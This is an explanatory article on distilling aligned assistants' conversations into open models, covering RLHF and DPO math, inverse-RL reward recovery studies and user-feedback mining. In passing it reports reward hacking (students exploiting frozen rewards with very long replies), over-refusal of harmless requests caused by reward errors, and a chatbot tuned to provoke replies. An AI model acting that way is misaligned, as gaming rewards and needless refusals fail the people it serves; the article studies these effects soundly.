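# Training open models on conversations with aligned assistants: which human preferences carry over

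## What does it mean to train an open model on an assistant's conversations?

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a large language model that its developer has tuned to answer questions and carry out requests, partly using human judgements about which replies are better. An open model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and train further. Many developers of open models have no such judgements of their own to train on. Some have instead trained their models to reproduce an already tuned assistant's replies in saved conversations with users, hoping the models would also learn the preferences behind those replies.

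For example, a tenant might write, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuff marks on the wall. Can he do that?" The assistant replies in five paragraphs. It warns that the answer depends on local law, explains that scuff marks usually count as normal wear and tear, suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions, mentions tenants' associations and ends by offering to draft a letter. The tenant answers, "Too long. Just give me two sentences I can send him." The assistant then writes a polite two-sentence message asking the landlord for the itemised list and the return of the deposit.

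### From text predictor to assistant

The developer of an assistant starts with a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026) says, "A base model does not answer you." Given the tenant's question, the model may well continue with a second tenant's complaint, because one complaint often follows another on a forum page.

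In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good replies to sample prompts, and the model learns to reproduce those replies word by word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote the replies. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

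Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Any two replies from a ranking make a preference pair, with the better one marked, so a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. For the tenant's question, a contractor might have placed a reply with the warning about local law above one that flatly says the landlord is in the wrong. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are collected because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He adds that the winner is only better than the alternatives shown, so both replies in a pair can be wrong.

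People cannot rank every reply that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a reward model to their choices. This is a further network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 1 amounts to a predicted 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply; a gap of 2 amounts to 88 per cent. Only differences between scores carry meaning.

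In the last stage, the model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ), which grows as the tuned model makes a reply more probable than the SFT model did. The penalty, whose strength is set by β, keeps the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Developers typically use it after SFT, according to *WildTrace* (2026).

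The contractors preferred replies from InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to those from the largest SFT-only model about 73 per cent of the time. They also preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the untuned GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Over 96 per cent of their data was in English, and the contractors often judged replies to prompts that customers had written, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73 per cent of the time. Still, the preferences were partly shared across contractors. Reward models trained on the choices of four groups of contractors predicted those of a fifth group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per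 cent for the groups they were trained on.

### The price of a preference

Published prices for human comparisons vary widely. Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* gives about $5 to $20 per comparison, versus less than a cent when a model is the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports only $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but the annotators delivered 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week over roughly nine months. Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 small. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the task got harder as the model improved because annotators increasingly found the two replies about equally good.

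Little of this material is public. Lambert writes that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release the data, and that as of 2026 he knows of no open model that comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He presumably means recent, competitive models, since *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) published 461,292 quality ratings from a project with more than 13,500 volunteers, along with its method and trained models. Anthropic has also released about 170,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Outside researchers have used them to build reward models, including those in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). These datasets are useful for research but much smaller than Meta's.

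Training on a finished assistant's conversations seems to avoid the expense. The assistant's provider has already paid for the comparisons that shaped the model's replies, so the developer of an open model doesn't need contractors to rank anything. The tenant's conversation costs the developer almost nothing if the tenant has already shared it, and a few cents at most if the developer has to request the replies.

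The practice took off in spring 2023, when developers first tuned open models on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training the best-known of these models, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), cost about $300. Developers of open models have since replaced that recipe. They now usually start with SFT on large mixtures of mostly model-written replies, then use preference tuning on model-generated pairs, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did in *Olmo 3*.

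### What the student receives

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Here, the aligned assistant is the teacher, which produces the outputs, and the open model is the student, which learns from them. What the student can learn depends on how much of the teacher the student's developer can observe.

At each position in a reply, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. In white-box distillation, the developer can read these probabilities and train the student to match them. A provider that offers its assistant only as a paid service usually returns just the text, so the developer has to use black-box distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual black-box method is plain SFT on the teacher's replies.

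*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives this from the white-box case. When only the sampled token is visible, the teacher's distribution is treated as putting all its probability on that token, and the loss at each position becomes −log p(token), where p is the student's probability for it. Suppose that after the words "scuff marks usually count as" the assistant gave "normal" a probability of 0.6 and "ordinary" 0.3. A white-box student would learn both probabilities, while a black-box student would only learn to make the sampled word, "normal", more likely. Many similar replies would reveal the proportions roughly, but a single conversation doesn't show which other words were likely. It also doesn't show the replies that tuning had taught the assistant to avoid, such as a flat declaration that the landlord is in the wrong.

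The text that reaches the student mixes the teacher's decisions with the style in which it expresses them. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which studies models that operate websites, separates the two and finds that the student learns both at once. In the assistant's first reply to the tenant, the advice to request an itemised list is a decision, while the five-paragraph layout and the courteous offer at the end are style. SFT cannot weight one above the other.

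A student model may also have many teachers today. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. Several of the datasets contain text from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other models. Any preferences such a student picks up come from several developers, each with its own annotators and instructions.

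### Where a preference could sit in the dialogue

The caution about local law and the offer of further help are the kind of features that people reward when they compare replies, and the preference for InstructGPT over its SFT-only version suggests that such features do appear in an assistant's replies. But nothing in the reply shows which features came from those comparisons. The fact about wear and tear probably comes from the base model's training text, the orderly structure may come from the demonstrations, and the length could come from the comparisons. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the better reply in a preference pair is often much longer, and that models trained on such pairs become wordy.

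The tenant, for whom the assistant wrote the reply, also states a preference outright when he says "Too long." In the usual form of black-box distillation, his reaction has almost no effect on the student. *SODA* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the loss covers only the assistant's tokens and the user's messages serve as context. The student therefore trains on the five paragraphs the tenant rejected with the same weight per token as on the two sentences he asked for. If the length of the first reply comes from contractors who liked thoroughness, this dialogue contains two conflicting preferences, and ordinary SFT copies the contractors' preference.

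The dialogue contains no preference pair, because its two replies answer different prompts. The second follows an explicit request for brevity. Kilcher and colleagues stored their conversations as trees, in which one message can have several competing replies, and volunteers ranked those replies. A saved chat is a single path through such a tree, so it has no competing replies to compare. Developers can also replace the original replies before training. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues drew 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a public conversation collection, and across their data they replaced completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones from GPT-4.1. If a developer replaced the first reply to the tenant in this way, "Too long" would follow a text that the tenant never saw.

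### Behaving as people prefer, and knowing what they prefer

People who recommend training on assistants' conversations often conflate two claims. The first is that a student model trained on the replies will itself reply in ways that people prefer. Evidence for this comes from showing people the student's replies next to another model's. The second is that someone who has only the text can infer the preferences well enough to predict which of two new replies people would choose. To test this, a researcher would have to build a scorer from the conversations and check it against human choices that were not used to build it.

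Either can be true without the other. A student might answer tenants as well as its teacher does and still be useless for ranking two answers written by someone else. Conversely, any reader can tell from "Too long" that the tenant wanted a shorter answer, but a student trained with ordinary SFT keeps writing five paragraphs.

An experiment by Chi and colleagues shows that the two can differ. They collected replies to 200,000 prompts from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher. They trained a discriminator alongside the student, using the same loss formula as a reward model, to score the teacher's replies above the student's. They then trained the student to write replies that the discriminator would score more highly. Human annotators compared these students with versions trained only with SFT on the teacher's text, and with the models before distillation. In almost every comparison, the students trained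 with the discriminator won more than half the time and lost less than 30 per cent, which is good evidence for the behavioural claim.

The discriminator had the form of a reward model, but no person had compared any replies for it, and "better" in its training data simply meant "written by GPT-5-Chat". In one variant, Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator and kept optimising the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was producing very long replies, up to 1,300 tokens, that no longer resembled the teacher's. This did not happen when they kept updating the discriminator on the student's latest output. The frozen discriminator had therefore learned to tell the teacher from the student at one point in training, which is much less than learning what people like. The result does not settle the claim about information, since models can also exploit reward models trained on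 real human comparisons. The implicit reward, a score that compares the teacher's probabilities before and after preference tuning, would be a more direct route to human preferences, but a saved conversation contains neither set of probabilities.

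## Do the assistant's replies contain human preferences?

The replies contain human preferences, mixed with everything else that made those replies likely. RLHF starts from the probability each reply had before tuning and raises or lowers it according to the reply's reward. Someone who knew the probabilities before and after tuning could calculate the differences in reward between replies. A conversation collection contains only samples from the tuned model, so it lacks the probabilities from before tuning.

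### How the reward gets into the probabilities

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, set out the argument in full. For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the replies y that π writes. It equals zero when the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart. The penalty in InstructGPT's training, averaged over replies, is the same quantity.

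Dividing the whole expression by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into a single logarithm, log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] ). The product in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because its values for all possible replies do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

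π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, training minimises KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so training can only change the KL term. That term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best possible π is π*.

RLHF therefore multiplies the old probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and a strong tilt towards high-scoring replies. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

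r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) takes a lot of compute to calculate because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for all replies to one prompt, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. The reward gap is then β times the difference in the replies' log-ratios, and DPO can fit the raters' choices using only that gap.

The derivation assumes that the tuned model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. A real network only gets near the optimum, so the identity is approximate for a real assistant.

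### The tenant's question in numbers

Suppose a model could answer the tenant from the previous section in only three ways, and that β is 1.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | log(tuned / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares flatly that the landlord is wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| Adds a warning about local law | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
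| Adds the warning and suggests an itemised list | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the tuned probabilities. The log-ratios in the last column rise in steps of 1, as the rewards do, and adding log Z = 1.03 to them gives the rewards.

The example also shows why RLHF does not train a model to always give the best reply. A model that always gave the third reply would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. The reference model has an average reward of 0.70 and no penalty. The tuned model has a reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, and its total of 1.03 is the highest possible.

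Someone who had only the tuned probabilities might treat their logarithms as rewards. The gaps would then be about 0.49 and 0.59 instead of 1 and 1. From the first gap, they would predict that 62 per cent of people prefer the second reply to the first, while the reward model predicts 73 per cent. The third reply was rare before tuning, and part of its reward offset that low initial probability.

In this case the order of the replies survives, but it doesn't always. For example, a stock phrase might have a reference probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, while a better phrase has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. After tuning, the stock phrase still has a probability of 0.77, so in a collection of this model's replies it would appear more than three times as often as the phrase people prefer.

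### What the conversations leave undetermined

Even both sets of probabilities determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount f(x) to the reward of every reply to a prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the tuned model. Rewards of −5, −4 and −3 would have produced the same table. The log-ratios therefore cannot show whether the best reply to the tenant was good, or whether it was better than a reply to a different prompt, such as a question about cooking.

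Explicit comparisons have the same weakness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that give each reply both an average reward and a spread, and proves that pairwise preferences cannot determine either uniquely. It proposes adding the probability that a single reply's value exceeds a set threshold, and two such thresholds are enough to identify both quantities. The missing constant doesn't affect choices between replies to the same prompt, which are what most preference tuning needs.

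The strength of the penalty, β, matters more, because the tuned probabilities depend on the rewards only through r/β. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with a β of 0.1 would have produced the same table. But with those rewards, only about 52 per cent of people prefer the second reply to the first, compared with 73 per cent under the original rewards. If a provider keeps β secret, even an outsider who had both models could recover only the order in which people ranked the replies, not how strong their preferences were.

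The provider of a closed assistant sells access to the tuned model but keeps the reference model inside the company, so an outsider does not have both. Without the reference model, almost any explanation fits the tuned model's replies. If the reference model had already given the three replies probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, every reward would be equal and the model would have learned nothing from the human comparisons. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. The logarithms of such an agent's choice probabilities are a reward function that explains its behaviour exactly as well as the true one. In the example, that is the reward with gaps of 0.49 and 0.59, which is correct if the reference model gave all three replies equal probability.

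A developer could try to train a stand-in for the missing model. When Rafailov and colleagues had preference pairs but not the SFT model behind them, they trained one on the preferred replies. This gives DPO a sensible starting point, but it does not help recover a reward from an assistant's conversations. A stand-in trained on those conversations comes to resemble the assistant, so the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a reply approaches 1, and the apparent reward disappears.

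The last difficulty is that a collection usually holds only one reply per prompt. In the example, 18 per cent of tenants would receive the flat declaration, but their saved conversations wouldn't show that it had the lowest reward. Sampling 100 replies from each model and counting them would estimate the gap between the second and third replies with a typical error of nearly 0.4, when the true gap is 1. Counting won't work for real replies, which are hundreds of tokens long and almost never repeat. Any practical method has to find features that distinguish the assistant's replies across thousands of different prompts.

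### What supervised fine-tuning copies

SFT needs none of these missing pieces, because it does not try to find the reward. When the training replies come from π*, the student's average loss is

−Σ π*(y|x) · log π_student(y|x) = H(π*) + KL(π* ‖ π_student),

where H(π*), the entropy of the teacher's replies, is a fixed number that measures how varied they are. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the example, a student that begins with the reference probabilities has a loss of 1.33, and a student that has reached the tuned probabilities has a loss of 1.00. Training removes the 0.32 between them (the figures are rounded), which is the same divergence the teacher built up during RLHF.

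A student that reaches this minimum behaves exactly as the preference-tuned teacher does. It has copied the whole tilt along with the reference model's behavior, and nothing in the student distinguishes the two. Comparing the student before and after SFT doesn't separate them either, because the student started from a different model. Suppose its probabilities for the three replies were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 before training. Moving to the teacher's 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 raises the probability of the second reply and lowers that of the third, so the student's log-ratios would rank the second reply highest, although the teacher's reward model scored the third highest.

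### Attempts to recover the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer a reward from behaviour, and the field began with robots and other control problems. For language models, it usually means training a scorer to rate one set of replies, the demonstrations, above another set. The second set takes the place of the reference model, so the result depends heavily on where those replies come from.

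In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They used a known reward, a toxicity classifier's score with its sign reversed. To rebuild that reward, they paired text from a tuned model with the untuned model's text for the same prompt. They then trained a single linear layer on the model's internal representations of the text to score the tuned model's text higher, with mistakes counting double.

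The rebuilt scorers classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger, though the abstract gives only "up to 85%". Joselowitz and colleagues also tuned the smaller model again with the rebuilt reward. Its toxicity ratio on one test was 0.056 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.041 with the rebuilt reward and 0.042 with the original reward.

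These accuracies may overstate how much could be learned from the tuned models' text. Joselowitz and colleagues write that the scorer in their main experiment learned from a pool of 1,500 sentences from Jigsaw, a public dataset of comments labelled as toxic or not. A scorer can learn what toxicity is from such labels without a tuned model. A smaller demonstration, with sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", addresses the question more directly. There the scorer reached a precision of 0.64 without toxic examples for contrast, and about 0.74 with them.

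The mathematical ambiguity also appeared in practice. Eight scorers saved at different points of one training run classified the sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because a practitioner can choose among several plausible rewards, but it is also a reason for caution when trying to identify which preferences shaped the model.

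In February 2026, Beigi, Jin and colleagues published a stronger test in *IR³*. They used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, as the baseline and five existing reward models as known targets. For each prompt, they took one reply from the tuned model and four from the baseline, and trained a scorer to pick out the tuned model's reply. Z(x) cancels too, because it affects all five candidates equally. The recovered score agreed with the known reward on 83.8 to 87.8 per cent of reply pairs, depending on the reward model. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81 to 0.89, and rose from 0.79 to 0.89 as the data grew from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs.

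Beigi and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement from tuning plain SFT recovers. The baseline's average reward was 2.15 and the tuned model's was 4.55. A student trained only on the tuned model's replies reached 3.78, about two thirds of the improvement, and GPT-4 preferred its replies to the tuned model's in 38.5 per cent of comparisons. A model tuned on the recovered score reached 4.41. Another reached 4.52 when trained using DPO, with the tuned model's replies as preferred and the baseline's as rejected. Since DPO involves no reinforcement learning, most of the advantage these two methods have over SFT probably comes from contrasting the tuned model's replies with the baseline's. This is good evidence that an assistant's replies contain information about the reward, and that much of this information can be used only when the replies are compared with the baseline's.

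That comparison is impossible with a closed assistant, so other researchers have used the student's own replies as the second set. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) mark the demonstration as preferred and the student's reply as rejected, fit a reward model to these pairs, and tune the student with it. They then repeat the process with the improved student's replies.

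In the first experiment, the demonstrations were 10,000 summaries of online posts, written by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained by RLHF on human preference data. The student had 1 billion parameters. Over successive rounds, the reward model's rankings more often matched human choices between summaries it had not seen in training, which is the kind of test the claim about information requires. The student also improved. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, its summaries beat the teacher's 24 per cent of the time after SFT and 33 per cent after the IRL rounds.

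In the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues used UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues, without stating who or what had written the replies. They tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, which requires it to pick the better of two replies. Its average accuracy rose from 55.9 to 69.8 per cent over two rounds, including increases from 37 to 80 per cent on chat questions and from 74 to 88 per cent on reasoning questions. On safety questions, accuracy fell from 62 to 49 per cent, no better than guessing, which shows that a reward recovered from conversations can be useful for some kinds of preference but not others. Perhaps the dialogues contained few requests that an assistant ought to refuse, so the reward model had little chance to learn that a refusal can be the better reply.

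The same test included an implicit reward from a student trained with SPIN, which also pairs demonstrations with the student's own replies but has no separate reward model. Its accuracy averaged 43.8 per cent after one round and 38.9 per cent after two, so it favoured the worse reply more often than the better one. The log-ratio identity guarantees a correct reward only for the model that RLHF produced and the reference model it started from. Zeng and colleagues' result suggests that a student's log-ratios can't be relied on to give one.

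In October 2025, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argued that SFT already learns a reward, even though nobody asks it to. They proved that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, an IRL method that assigns a value to each possible next step. Let Q(s, a) be the value of adding token a to the text s, and let V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all possible tokens. The model's log-probability for a token is then Q(s, a) − V(s). Inverse Q-learning maximises

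Σ [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ] − V(s_0)

over the demonstrations, where t counts the tokens. The V terms cover every position from the start of the reply to its end, and the value after the last token is zero. They can therefore be paired differently, each with the token that follows it, which gives Σ [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) ]. This is the log-probability of the whole reply, and maximising it is exactly what SFT does. The proof requires that later tokens count as much as earlier ones and that no further constraint is placed on the reward.

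The theorem is correct under those conditions, but it is weaker than the phrase "learns a reward" suggests. The reward is the student's own log-probability, apart from terms that do not affect which behaviour is best. Such a reward exists for any model trained on any text, even text that expresses no human preferences. It reflects correct spelling and common phrases as well as whatever people liked about the replies.

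Li and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They trained four open models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, whose replies come from language models, and then tuned each model further with a reward taken from its own probabilities. Using the plain log-probability as the reward mostly made the models worse. GPT-4o rated them above the SFT versions in only 40 to 51 per cent of comparisons, partly because every extra token lowers a reply's log-probability, so the reward favoured short replies. When Li and colleagues first subtracted the log-probability under a copy of the student saved halfway through SFT, the win rate rose to between 55 and 67 per cent. This difference has the form of an implicit reward, but the halfway copy is not the teacher's reference model, so the difference isolates what the student learned in the second half of SFT.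 In their worked example, the reward is low at the wrong number in a calculation of overtime pay, which is a useful signal about correctness but has little to do with taste.

Being able to tell an assistant's replies from another model's is far from knowing which replies are better, as a method from July 2026 called PARED shows. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) describe each reply by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these numbers to learn to separate demonstrations from another model's replies, and its output becomes the reward. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than humans, as Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge.

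The classifier ranked a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random reply from the other model 83 per cent of the time for replies meant for adults and 91 per cent for those meant for children. Wiliński and colleagues then used the classifier to choose the best of 16 replies from a single model. An AI judge preferred the chosen reply to a random alternative in 58 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. For adults the figure was 54 per cent, too close to half to rule out chance. The 16 replies were often much alike, which Wiliński and colleagues think may explain these lower figures. A classifier can also recognise GPT-5.1 by features that don't affect quality.

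The reward was more useful as a training signal. With 4,000 demonstrations, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned by SFT beat its original version in 79 per cent of decided comparisons, and PARED raised this to 86 per cent. Part of that gain may come from Google's Gemma, the language model that supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, rather than from the demonstrations. Maximising those two scores directly after SFT gave 74 per cent, so the demonstrations did contribute to the Qwen student's result. For a Gemma student, maximising the scores directly worked better than PARED, at 76 per cent against 62 per cent.

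The reward was also easy to exploit when Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating it. The classifier had learned to associate longer replies with GPT-5.1, and the student's average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens under the frozen reward. By then the classifier nearly always rated the student's replies above the real demonstrations. Refitting the classifier during training kept the replies near 650 tokens. Chi and colleagues' discriminator had failed in much the same way when it was frozen.

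None of these five studies learned a reward from human-written replies to prompts. Apart from the Jigsaw comments and the unattributed UltraChat dialogues, all the demonstrations came from language models. Joselowitz et al., Beigi et al. and Zeng et al. used demonstrations from models that had been preference-tuned with a known reward. The studies are therefore direct evidence about assistants' replies. They are weaker evidence about human preferences, because they usually measured success by agreement with a reward model or an AI judge.

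### Whose preferences the reward represents

In the identity, r is the score from the provider's reward model. It reflects people's preferences only as far as that model does, and those preferences are only one influence on the model. Raters are paid workers who follow the company's instructions on what a good reply looks like. A rater who enjoys a blunt answer about a landlord may still mark it down because the guidelines ask for a warning about local law. The tuned model's replies then reflect the company's policy, and no calculation on the probabilities can separate that policy from the rater's taste.

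Some of the comparisons may not come from people. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which a language model judges the replies and humans contribute only a written rubric. Beigi and colleagues tried to recover five reward models, including one trained on such AI feedback, from the UltraFeedback dataset, and one trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. Their method recovered the first slightly better than the second, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.87, so a successful reconstruction does not show that the preferences were human. In the PARED experiments, the "preferences" of children came from GPT-5.1 replies written for a child audience, and no child took part.

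When human raters disagree, a single reward averages their preferences, and tuning can then hide the disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a long answer and 40 per cent a short one, and the reference model writes both equally often. A reward model that fits these choices gives the long answer an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a β of 1, the tuned model writes long answers 60 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.1, the advantage is multiplied by ten in the exponent, and the model writes long answers 98 per cent of the time. A developer who trains on this second model's conversations would see almost only long answers, although 40 per cent of the raters preferred short ones.

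The same formula applies to the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a feature by e, replies with that feature become exp(e/β) times as likely relative to the others, just as if people had preferred it. Beigi and colleagues looked for such errors by breaking their recovered rewards into small components and checking which were unusually active in replies known to be bad. In a model whose training had favoured long replies, they found 22 suspicious components, which rewarded wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. In a model trained for harmlessness, they found 19, mostly for stock refusals and hedging phrases. The search needs 100 to 500 examples of a fault, so it finds only faults that somebody has already noticed.

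In tests by Beigi and colleagues, a model optimised on a flawed reward refused 23.4 per cent of plainly harmless requests. When they penalised the suspicious components, the figure dropped to 8.2 per cent, while the model refused slightly more of the harmful requests than before. The extra refusals of harmless requests came from errors in the reward model, but in a saved conversation they look exactly like the caution that raters wanted.

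## What do the users' own messages reveal about their preferences?

When the tenant answers "Too long", he is judging one particular reply, and he is the person who needed it. His reaction is therefore more direct evidence of his preference than the contractors' guesses that shaped the assistant's text. But users' messages are also harder to interpret, because many simply continue the task, satisfied users seldom say so, and users who close the window leave no comment.

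### What a reaction shows about the reply before it

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts explicit reactions into five kinds. The table illustrates each with a message the tenant might have written and adds a sixth kind, the abandoned conversation.

| Reaction | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
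| Praise | "Great, thanks" | The reply was good enough | Whether another reply would have been better, or the user was only being polite |
| Correction | "No, I meant the deposit, not the rent" | What was wrong, and often the remedy | Whether the rest of the reply was good |
| Bare complaint | "That's wrong" | The reply failed this user | Which part failed, and whether the user is right |
| Request for clarification | "Even in a furnished flat?" | Something he expected may be missing | Whether this is just a new question |
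| Rephrased request | "Can he keep it, yes or no?" | The reply did not settle the matter | Whether the reply or the first wording was at fault |
| No further message | | Very little | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |

The tenant's message is a correction, but an ambiguous one. He first asked whether the landlord could keep the deposit, and then wanted something to send. The five paragraphs may have been a fair answer to his first question and seemed wrong only once he had a different task in mind.

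This ambiguity affects every estimate of how common feedback is. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched the multi-turn conversations in WildChat and found satisfaction in 1.3 per cent of utterances and dissatisfaction in 4.4 per cent. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from a version of WildChat with over a million conversations, and counted 1.25 per cent as praise but 26.5 per cent as renewed attempts with feedback. The latter category includes any refinement of the original request, so "now make it shorter" counts whether the user is annoyed or just taking the next step.

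The most tempting signal is the point at which a user stops replying, because every conversation ends and nobody has to interpret any words. An experiment with a chatbot that predates current assistants shows the danger of relying on it. In 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot, a chatbot for social conversation, to the public. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used 3.1 million of its replies to train classifiers that predict how a person will react. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies at each turn, and a classifier chose among them.

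Choosing the reply that a classifier rated most likely to get any answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 per cent, and of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the original chatbot's. Choosing for a joyful answer of at least five words instead lowered the shares to 8.5 and 6 per cent, and the new replies won 9.5 percentage points more comparisons than they lost. Choosing for answers of 20 words or more gave the largest lead, 12 points, but also made 12.5 per cent of replies unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was provoking people into responding. For an assistant, conversation length is probably an even worse signal, since a tenant who asked for a letter has no reason to keep talking once he has it.

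### Extracting feedback from a million conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues worked with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers first read 300 multi-turn conversations, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Of these instances, 37 were rephrased requests and only 9 were praise.

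They then automated the search with Mixtral, an open model. After dropping conversations with a single exchange, they had 334,319 left. They gave Mixtral each conversation with a description of the five kinds of reaction, and asked it to copy out any passage containing feedback and name its kind. A script discarded any sample whose passage didn't appear in one of the user's messages or whose label was invalid. This left 173,859 samples from 115,312 conversations, with about 15 negative samples for every positive one.

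In the hand-marked conversations, the method flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched the human annotation, giving a precision of 43 per cent and a recall of 58 per cent. Only 38 of those 58 also had the right label, although the method never confused praise with complaint. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, after a model had described how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

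The list of categories was essential. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out and asked Mixtral only for passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693, none of which matched the annotation. Many were opening requests, written before there was any reply to judge. Asking Mixtral to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the top score to over 96 per cent of its answers.

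To find out whether such noisy labels are useful, they trained three base models on 8,448 replies that users had praised. A human judge, blind to which model wrote each reply, preferred the trained versions to the untrained ones in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons. But almost any chat data should improve a base model, so they also trained a Mistral model on an equal number of randomly chosen chats as a control. GPT-4 preferred this control to the base model in 75 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the Mistral model trained on praised replies in 78 per cent. When two open reward models were used as judges, the difference was four and six points. Ordinary distillation therefore explains most of the gain, and the users' praise explains only a small part.

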